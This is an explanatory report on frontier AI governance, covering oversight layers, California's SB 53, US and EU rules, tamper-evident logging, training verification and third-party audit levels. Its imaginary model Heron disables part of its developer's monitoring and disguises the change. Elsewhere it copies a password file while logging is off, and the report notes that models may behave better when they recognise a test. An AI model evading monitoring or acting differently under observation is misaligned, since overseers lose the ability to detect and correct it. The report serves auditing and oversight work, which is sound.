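# Institutional designs for governing frontier AI: auditing, evaluation networks and release controls

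## What are the layers of frontier AI governance?

Frontier AI governance is the set of institutions, rules and practices that companies, governments and outside experts use to check the most capable AI models and limit what people can do with them. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build these models. The models write software, help with research and find security flaws in code, and attackers can use the same skills. No single body handles all of the oversight. Developers keep records of their own work, and outside auditors examine part of it. Government laboratories test some models before public release, and companies or officials may restrict who gets access to a dangerous capability. Companies and countries also share test results and incident reports through various channels.

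Most of these arrangements are a few years old, and events in 2026 put them under strain. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two new models from foreign nationals, so the company switched them off for everyone. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back a launch that month. In December six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

### Models, developers and weights

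A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls its weights. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computer chips can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet (closed weights). Others publish the weights for anyone to download (open weights). This choice matters for governance because a developer can cut off a customer of a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

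"At or near the highest capability" is loose, so anyone writing a rule has to set a threshold. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside checks on developers, include any system no more than a year behind the state of the art. California's SB 53, a 2025 law whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model by computing power, as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, calls for a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models".

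Computing power is a convenient legal trigger because a developer can calculate it in advance, but it has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of these models still advanced the frontier, in remarks reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*. He added that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic now recommends a threshold ten times lower. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definition.

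### The life of a model

Training comes first, in two phases. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.

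Internal use usually comes next. The developer's staff use the model, sometimes to build its successor, while the public may not know that it exists. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, so a company can use a model internally every day without having deployed it. To address this gap, the law requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

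Limited release gives a model only to chosen users. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, from the public but shared a version with selected firms, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, to help them secure their software, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). General release opens a model to anyone who signs up. Anthropic was using both kinds of release on 9 June 2026, when the public could use Claude Fable 5 but only a small group of vetted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*.

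The last stage is withdrawal, which came within days for those two models. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, and the company suspended it for all customers to ensure compliance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Withdrawal can be temporary, and Mythos was back online for some users by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Open-weight models have no withdrawal stage, because a developer can stop distributing the file but cannot take back the copies.

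### Why outsiders want a say

The developer knows more about the risks than anyone else. It runs most of the tests, holds the logs (time-ordered records of what the model and its users did) and chooses what to publish. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem in the summary of its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." Outsiders can see least when a developer uses a model internally, because they have no product to examine.

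People outside the company bear part of the harm when a release goes wrong. A hospital that loses its records to a criminal using a capable model has no contract with the developer and had no say in the release. The developer collects the revenue from an early launch but pays for only a fraction of the damage if the launch was a mistake, so even an honest company will tend to accept more risk than the hospital would. The hospital may also be in another country, outside the jurisdiction of the government that supervises the developer.

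Developers have reasons not to publish everything. Competitors could use their weights and training methods, and criminals could use a detailed account of how a model breaks into a server. The usual compromise is to let a trusted outsider examine the material and report on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions on risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement where they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR does not sell the model.

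Outside control also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. In a June 2026 statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI argued that government control over access keeps the best tools from people who defend computer networks, among others.

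### Five layers and their jobs

The checks on frontier models fall into five layers, each with its own job.

- **Records** supply evidence. They include logs, test results and published safety policies, and without them later checks have little to go on.
- **Audits** verify claims. An outside body with access to non-public information checks whether the developer's statements about safety and security are true. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, the AI Assurance Levels, with more confidence in the findings at each step up.
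- **Government evaluation** measures independently. A public body runs its own tests on the model, sometimes with classified knowledge that no private auditor has.
- **Release controls** act on the result. They decide who may use the model, under what conditions and for how long.
- **Sharing** lets others learn. Test results and incident reports reach developers, agencies and countries that did not produce them.

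The table gives the main institutions. Some reports since October 2026 call CAISI by a longer acronym, CAISSI.

| Institution | Where it sits | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Private companies | Keep records, test their own models, decide on release |
| METR | US nonprofit | Assesses developers, in some cases with inside access |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology, US Commerce Department | Tests frontier models |
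| National Security Agency (NSA) | US Defense Department | Leads work on the classified cyber test under Executive Order 14409 |
| Office of Emergency Services | State of California | Receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments |
| AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | UK government | Tests frontier models, including on hacking tasks |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act |
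| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") | Government bodies from several countries | Connects national evaluators |

### One imaginary model

Suppose a large Californian developer finishes training a model, Heron, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In the company's own tests, Heron finds previously unknown flaws in widely used server software and writes working attacks on them without human help.

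The first products are the developer's records of how it trained Heron, which tests it ran, how much computing time it allowed and what Heron did. Nearly all of this stays inside the company, but SB 53 requires the developer to disclose some of the information. It must publish its general framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. When the developer releases Heron, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played in them. It sends the summary on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

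Suppose the developer now claims that Heron refuses requests for help with break-ins, and that thieves could not steal its weights. An auditor with access to the logs, the model and the staff tests both claims. It may find that the refusals work in the public chat product but that engineers can switch them off internally without a second person's approval. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, and giving the public a summary or a redacted version.

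Next, the government runs its own tests. Under Executive Order 14409, the developer may offer Heron to federal agencies for a review of up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and a classified test determines whether Heron counts as a covered frontier model. CAISI had already made voluntary early-access agreements with several developers in May 2026, according to the consultancy EY. The agencies learn how good Heron is at hacking, but the public may learn very little because the threshold is classified. The developer can also decline to take part. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, identifies this as one of several possible gaps in coverage.

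Release controls are the layer for acting on test results. If the government's testers get past Heron's refusals in an afternoon, for example, the developer can postpone general release and give Heron to twenty banks, power companies and software makers, so that they can repair the flaws before criminals find them. This layer produces a list of permitted users, which the government may receive, and a set of conditions.

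Two months later, during a routine job inside the company, Heron disables part of the developer's monitoring and disguises the change. If this materially raises catastrophic risk, it is a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, and the developer has 15 days from discovery to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If someone's life were in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The software flaws that Heron found can go to the federal clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities that the executive order provides for. CAISI might describe its test methods to UK AISI and other members of the Network. The public would have to wait for the state's annual report, which is due from 2027 and contains anonymised, aggregated information. Rival developers have no right to the original report, even if their own models are about to do the same thing.

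If Heron had taken 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, it would fall below California's threshold even with the same hacking ability. Its developer would not have to produce a release report on Heron, and SB 53 would only encourage it to report the incident. The federal test would still apply because it measures cyber capability, but the federal process is voluntary. The developer could therefore largely choose whether Heron went through all five layers or missed most of them.

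### Voluntary, binding and informal control

How much a layer can restrain a developer depends on the force behind it. A developer can drop a voluntary commitment without legal penalty. Binding law, including an official order with legal force, creates duties that a government can enforce. Informal pressure is a request that officials make, without invoking a legal power, to a company that has reasons to stay on good terms with them.

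The December 2026 pledges on auditors are voluntary. They set dates for an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September, committing each company to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Press accounts describe the accord as having four layers, in a narrower sense of the word: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The company runs these itself or hires others to do so. SB 53, by contrast, is binding and carries civil penalties, and the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was also mandatory.

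OpenAI's experience in June 2026 is harder to classify. Two White House offices asked the company to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was not the company's preferred arrangement. Quartz (2026), citing accounts of the memo, reported that the first release went to 20 partners and that the government approved each one individually. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration, a White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted."

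The official had a point about the law, since Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. But the request reached OpenAI about two weeks after a binding order had taken Anthropic's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat it as more than a request.

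## What records must a developer keep so that others can check it?

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model described above, passes its safety tests in March and goes on sale in May. An auditor who chats with the product in June cannot tell whether it is still the model that passed. The developer may have retrained it in April, and the auditor could find that out only from the developer's records.

For others to check its work, a developer must keep records of where the model came from, how the developer trained it, what happened in its tests, and what it did once people were using it.

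### What each record can prove

A lineage record identifies the exact weights behind each version of a model, the model that version was made from, and what changed in between. Often the change is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. It can also be distillation, where a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an older one. Lineage matters because a test result describes one set of weights. If the developer fine-tuned Heron 1.0 to make Heron 1.1, the refusals that testers saw in 1.0 are weak evidence about 1.1. Distillation is harder to trace afterwards because the new model need not share any weights with the old one, so a record of which model's outputs went into the training data may be the best evidence. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that automatically issues a signed "bill of materials" for each model, with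 hashes (digital fingerprints, explained below) that reveal later tampering. The prototype handles only simple models trained on tables and images.

Training records cover the data, the code, the settings, the amount of computation and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through. A developer can use them to support a claim that training Heron took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, or that its training data contained no working attack code. Even a perfect list of the data files is of limited use if nobody knows where the files came from, and the labels recording their origin and licensing can be unreliable. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the Data Provenance Initiative found licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets.

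An evaluation transcript is the full record of a test: the prompt, the model's outputs, any tools it used and how the testers scored it. A score of 12% on a hacking test could mean that Heron is bad at hacking, that it refused most of the tasks, or that the test software kept crashing, and the transcript shows which. People can also use transcripts to answer new questions about old tests, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its own.

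Usage logs are the main record of what a model does in public use. They show who sent what to which version of the model, when, and what the model did. For an agent, a model that acts through software by running code or sending emails, the log has to include each action and its result, because the agent's final message to the user may not mention, for example, that it deleted a file.

Content provenance is often mentioned alongside these records, but it is a separate matter. The C2PA standard, from an industry coalition, attaches a signed statement of origin and editing history to an image, video or other file. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the output itself. Both can help someone work out that a picture came from an AI system, but neither shows whether that system is dangerous, for example whether it would help a criminal break into a hospital.

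### Making a log hard to rewrite

All four records sit on the developer's computers, where the developer could edit them. Cryptographic hashes make the editing detectable.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, finding two files with the same hash is impractical. The developer can therefore give a regulator the hash of Heron's weights on the day of the safety tests. If an auditor later hashes the weights on the company's servers and gets the same string, they are the same weights. The auditor needs access to the servers because, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a provider could quietly serve a smaller or more compressed model than the one it advertises, and a hash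 on a website would not reveal that.

A log keeps growing, so it needs a hash chain, in which each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. They could hide this by recomputing every later entry, so someone outside the company must hold a copy of a recent hash. This makes the log tamper-evident, meaning the developer can still change it, but not without leaving a mismatch.

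Checking one entry in a long chain means working through all the entries after it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. Suppose Heron's log for one day has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries.

1. The developer hashes every entry, producing 1,048,576 hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288.
3. It repeats the pairing until one hash remains, after 20 rounds. This is the root.
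4. It sends the root to a regulator the same day.

Months later, an investigator asks whether a particular entry was in the log. The developer hands over the entry and 20 hashes, one for the neighbour at each level of the tree. The investigator hashes the entry, joins the result to the first neighbour's hash, hashes the pair, and repeats this at each level. If the final result equals the root, the entry was in the log when the regulator received the root. With 32-byte hashes, the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and the investigator never sees the other 1,048,575 entries. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. The same method would protect a set of test transcripts or a register of release decisions.

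Now suppose that Heron took 1,048,577 actions that day, and that the logging software was off for one of them, when Heron copied a customer's password file. Every entry in the tree still passes the check, and no one can tell from the 20 hashes that an event is missing. The method also can't detect an entry that was false when the developer wrote it. In the earlier example, Heron disabled part of the developer's monitoring, and a Merkle tree would have preserved the incomplete log that resulted.

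More cryptography on the same log cannot fix this, but a second record that the developer does not control, such as the customer's own server log, can help. Investigators can look for events that appear in only one of the two.

### Checking how a company trained its model

Missing entries are also the central problem in checking training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addresses it with records made by the chips, so that governments could enforce rules on large training runs, including rules agreed between countries. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in memory. Its firmware, or built-in control software, would freeze the chip at random moments, hash those weights and store the hash where the owner could not alter it. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would pick chips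 at random, read the hashes and ask for a transcript that accounts for each one. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, because a company with secret chips could train a model without creating any entries.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. Take a company with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each saving a snapshot every ten days on average. To perform 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, the company would need about 3,800 of the chips, and about 95% of those would save at least one snapshot in that time. A chip chosen at random therefore has roughly a 3.6% chance of holding evidence of the run. Inspecting 63 chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding at least one, which comes to about 770 inspections a year. Shavit estimated that covering the whole world for runs of this size would take about 232 inspectors, when the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280. (The calculation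 counts only snapshots from after a run passes the legal limit, so the guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the limit.)

The number of inspections needed rises quickly as training runs get smaller. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at the same company would take about 24,300 inspections a year. This matters more now than in 2023 because developers have learned to build frontier models with less computation. Shavit also acknowledged that companies already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling. Some chips would have to be exempt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this kind of on-chip logging was one to five years away.

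Even with perfect chips, an inspector has to decide whether the training transcript is genuine. Re-running the entire training run would settle this, but a government that did so routinely would need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined. Under a 2021 scheme called proof-of-learning, the inspector instead re-runs a few randomly chosen stretches between checkpoints. Researchers soon found ways to cheat, and *SciCheck* (2026) notes that a forger can produce a log that passes using less computation than honest training requires. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes another trick, in which the supposed training code overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data.

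In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) blocked several of these routes. The developer must commit in advance to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so it cannot pick a convenient starting point afterwards. They also found that a model does unusually well, for a while, on text it has just seen. If a transcript lists a batch of text between checkpoints 39 and 40, the model's error on that batch should therefore drop noticeably between them. This held in experiments on GPT-2 and other small language models, and the checks used as little as 1.3% of the original training computation. But the method has no mathematical guarantee, will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, and assumes that the checker may see the data and the weights.

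Newer research tries to remove those limits. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a computation followed certain steps without revealing the private data that went into it. Anyone can check the proof in seconds, but producing it takes much longer. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of an efficient form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, three months of training would need 250 years of proving on the same hardware. A developer can instead prove that a given checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor picks, without proving how the checkpoint was trained. This takes less computation, and the amount doesn't depend on how long training took.

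Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, accept a small chance of missing a false update in exchange for speed. After every update to the weights, their software computes a compact fingerprint, hashes it and adds it to a signed chain. It also replays a random 1% of the updates. Replay alone would catch a single false update 1% of the time, but it would catch at least one of 300 false updates about 95% of the time, and the fingerprints make it hard to hide a large change in a single update. The system can show whether a document was in the training data, which the memorisation test cannot do reliably when a developer has secretly added material. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

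This is the most practical of the recent designs, but the certificate grows with the model, and frontier models are far larger than the ones in the experiments. It also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine and that the trainer supposedly cannot forge. That seems a fair assumption about an academic lab, but it is riskier for a company with billions of dollars at stake. *OVIG* (2026) has a committee do the replay instead. The trainer first commits to its record, and then a random draw picks the parts that the committee re-runs. The trainer gets paid only if every part passes.

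Training records do not establish that a model is safe. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that they might one day show that a developer trained a model to follow a particular published set of principles. How to do that in practice, especially without exposing private information, is an open problem. Even then, only tests of the model's behaviour can address whether it learned the principles.

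### Identifying agents and logging what they do

Training happens in a few large data centres, while agents constantly act on other people's systems. Suppose an agent places 400 duplicate orders with a wholesaler overnight. The wholesaler sees requests from a cloud computing company's address and can't tell who is responsible. It can block the address, which also blocks every other customer who uses it, or put up with the orders.

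An agent identifier would work like a number plate. Each request would carry a label giving the model and version, the company operating the agent, and a number for that particular copy. The operator would sign the label cryptographically so that others could not fake it. The wholesaler could then block one agent and send its number to the operator, who would look it up in an activity log. The log would need to show the instruction the agent received, each action it took, the permission it relied on and the result. If the agent handed part of the job to a second agent, the second agent's log would need to include the first one's number so that the work could be traced back. The wholesaler's own records also provide the independent check that a Merkle tree lacks, since an order that appears in them but not in the operator's log suggests that the log is incomplete.

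Criminals will omit identifiers from their agents, since they can run an open-weight model on their own machines with no logging. Identifiers are therefore mainly useful for tracing accidents and holding legitimate operators responsible. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but permanent identifiers would also let them track one person's agent across sites. Temporary identifiers that only the operator can link to a customer would reduce this problem, but anyone with a complaint would have to trust the operator to respond.

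Even Europe's rules for the most advanced models make "model identifications" and incident monitoring tools for agents optional. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of an EU code described below, lists both as examples of safety measures, and a developer may choose others.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the EU AI Office or national authorities on request, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The July 2026 amendments kept this duty, as the European Commission's *Article 53* shows. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but developers of models released before August 2025 have until August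 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance some other way.

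The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form for the basic documentation, with fields for a secure hash of the model, where one is available, and the names of any models that the developer modified or fine-tuned to make it. Distillation is easier to miss, since it would most likely appear in a separate description of the models used to generate artificial training data. The level of detail depends on the reader. The AI Office can get the amount of training computation to two significant figures, national authorities get only the order of magnitude, and companies building products on the model get neither.

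The safety chapter applies to the small group of most advanced models. Before launch, the developer must send the AI Office a report that includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, five random samples have only about a 5% chance of including an example. To partly make up for the small sample, the developer must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

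Signatories to the code keep the model documentation, and detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety measures, for ten years after the model reaches the market. They keep incident records for at least five years. The code is much looser about records of everyday use, listing "privacy-preserving logging" as one of eleven suggested monitoring methods. After a serious incident, however, the developer must provide an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs that contributed to it, and if it has deleted those inputs it can only report that it does not have them.

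### Privacy, secrets and storage

Logs of use are the most sensitive records. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, and engineers paste in their employers' code, so an archive of five years of conversations would attract thieves as well as investigators. Hashing helps a little, because outsiders can hold the root of the hash tree while the conversations stay with the developer. The developer should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it, so that someone who suspects an entry reads "approved" can't check by hashing that word and comparing. Nobody can recover a deleted message from its hash, though the hash can confirm that a copy from somewhere else is genuine.

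A developer could compromise by keeping the outline of each session for years and deleting the contents after a few weeks unless someone has reported an incident. The outline would show that Heron opened a password file at 02:14, but if the theft came to light six months later, nobody could find out what had prompted Heron to open it. That loss may be acceptable for private conversations, but it is harder to accept for agents that can move money or change a company's software. The users of such agents are often businesses that already keep records of their employees doing the same work.

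Trade secrets are the main objection to sharing training records, since a full transcript is close to a recipe for the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it for them. Under the EU's transparency chapter, the AI Office must give a legal basis for each request and may ask only for items it strictly needs. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the data and the weights, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they leave the training procedure visible, which is often secret too. If both sides can agree on a data centre they trust, re-running parts of the training there would keep the details from the public.

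Storage is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. One copy of the weights of a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 checkpoints would take 2,000 terabytes. An exact replay needs additional data that could multiply this several times. At ordinary cloud prices, storing the weights alone would cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, which is small compared with the cost of training such a model but significant for a university lab. *SciCheck* reduces the burden by committing to the checkpoints from each pass through the data with a single Merkle root, then keeping only the stretches randomly selected for checking. But an investigator with a new suspicion two years later could replay only those stretches.

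## What does a third-party audit examine, and what access does it need?

Good records can show that the Heron on sale in June is the same model that passed its safety tests in March. An auditor still has to judge whether the tests were any good, because the public will never see most of the evidence.

Brundage and colleagues published a detailed plan in January 2026 for frontier AI auditing, which they define as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. If the developer says it tested Heron for two weeks, the auditor can verify that from the test logs and evaluate whether two weeks was long enough. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which outside researchers who test a public product don't have. The plan is for closed-weight models, and only parts of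 it apply to open-weight ones.

### The risks and the company

The plan covers harms that people can trace directly to something a company did or failed to do. It groups them into four categories:

- intentional misuse, such as a criminal using Heron to break into a hospital's network
- unintended behaviour, such as Heron permanently deleting a customer's files
- information security failures, such as the theft of Heron's weights
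- "emergent social phenomena", such as users becoming emotionally dependent on Heron

Slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, fall outside the plan.

An auditor could test Heron thoroughly and still be wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four causes. The developer may have a riskier version of Heron elsewhere, perhaps one built for a single customer without the usual filters. It may change the product after the audit, for example by letting Heron run code. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, as when an attacker splits a break-in into ten harmless-looking requests and sends each one in a separate chat. Finally, the public product may be well defended while the servers that hold the weights are not, so a thief could steal the weights and run Heron without any safeguards.

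Auditors would examine the whole company, including its models, software, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware matters because a large block of unexplained computing time could be an undisclosed training run.

The plan's eight principles include covering all four risks and looking at the whole company. The plan also calls for auditors to have deep but secure access and to state how much confidence their audits provide. Auditors should be independent experts with no direct financial stake in the company. They should follow a standard process but choose their own tests, and their reports should clearly explain the scope, the reasoning and anything the company refused to show.

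The eighth principle is continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. A launch or serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor the product's settings for changes. If the developer changed Heron enough to undermine a finding, the finding would lapse until someone rechecked it.

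### What is there to audit against?

An auditor can judge a developer against the law, industry practice or the developer's own promises. Those promises matter because California's SB 53 makes a developer liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own published safety framework. But an auditor can catch a violation only if the framework commits the developer to something specific.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting quotations and their reasoning.

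Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Under most, the company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". An auditor can't find a company in breach of a promise to consider something. The threat of a fine might even encourage companies to make vaguer promises.

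Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks said, which may differ from what the companies did. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Scoring also involved judgement, and one of the co-authors had led the earlier work that the benchmark came from. AI companies have had far less time to develop these practices than airlines or nuclear operators. Still, the examples of vague wording are hard to dismiss, even if one doubts the exact percentages.

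Laws fill some of the gaps. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both cover information security fully, but according to Brundage and colleagues, SB 53 does not cover emergent social phenomena at all. They conclude that no detailed, universally accepted set of criteria exists yet. Two competent auditors could therefore agree on every fact about Heron but still disagree on whether its developer had done enough.

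### Four levels of assurance

Audits also differ in thoroughness. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) let readers tell a three-week check from a three-year investigation. The costs in the table are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Differences between paperwork and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
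| AAL-2: moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | All models and training data; relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered chips | Several million dollars a year |
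| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for how it trained the model and which other models it has. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that Heron could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests, confirms that the audited model is the one on sale, and might conclude that the company followed its release rules for that launch. An AAL-2 audit would catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company determined to deceive the auditor could probably still do so.

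AAL-3 is designed to catch most lies. The auditor would account for the company's computing power so closely that a large secret training run would show up. AAL-4 is for cases in which the parties expect each other to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027.

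A higher level can be bad news for the company. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that Heron's safeguards are terrible.

### What each kind of access can show

Suppose the developer claims that Heron's safeguards block requests for help with break-ins. The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on what the developer lets it see.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send requests and read the replies. Suppose it tries 300 different requests for help with a break-in, and Heron refuses them all. If future requests were drawn at random from the same kinds, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 would succeed. But attackers keep trying until something works, then share it online, so this estimate doesn't cover them. The auditor can fairly say that it found no way to get Heron to help, which is weaker than the developer's claim.

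The auditor learns more if it can switch the safeguards off. A request to Heron might fail because the developer trained Heron to refuse it, or because a separate filter blocked it first. If Heron helps with 120 of the 300 requests once the filter is off, the developer is relying heavily on the filter, and a fault in it would be dangerous. The auditor can also test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. If this version can't carry out a break-in even with skilled testers helping it, the safeguards matter less for now.

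White-box access includes the weights and the model's internal activity, which is the numbers it computes while working on an answer. Gray-box access, which AAL-2 requires, gives the auditor only part of this. With white-box access, the auditor can retrain a copy of Heron and measure how much effort it takes to remove the refusals. If a few hundred examples are enough, the developer's claim holds only as long as nobody steals the weights. The auditor can also check the internal activity for signs that Heron recognises a test and behaves better because of it, but researchers can't yet read this activity reliably enough to be sure.

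Documents show what happens outside the test. Configuration records might show that twelve corporate customers use a version of Heron without the filter, and an incident report might describe an attacker who got past it in April. The auditor would then have to conclude that the claim holds for the public product but not for the company as a whole.

Interviews help an auditor find things nobody wrote down, or that it would not have known to look for. An engineer might mention that staff turn off the filter when it slows the service. That remark is weak evidence on its own, but the auditor can use it to decide which logs to request. With all five kinds of access, the auditor could say that the safeguards withstood strong attacks, that they run in every version on sale, and that it found no successful misuse in the records. It still could not rule out an attack nobody has thought of.

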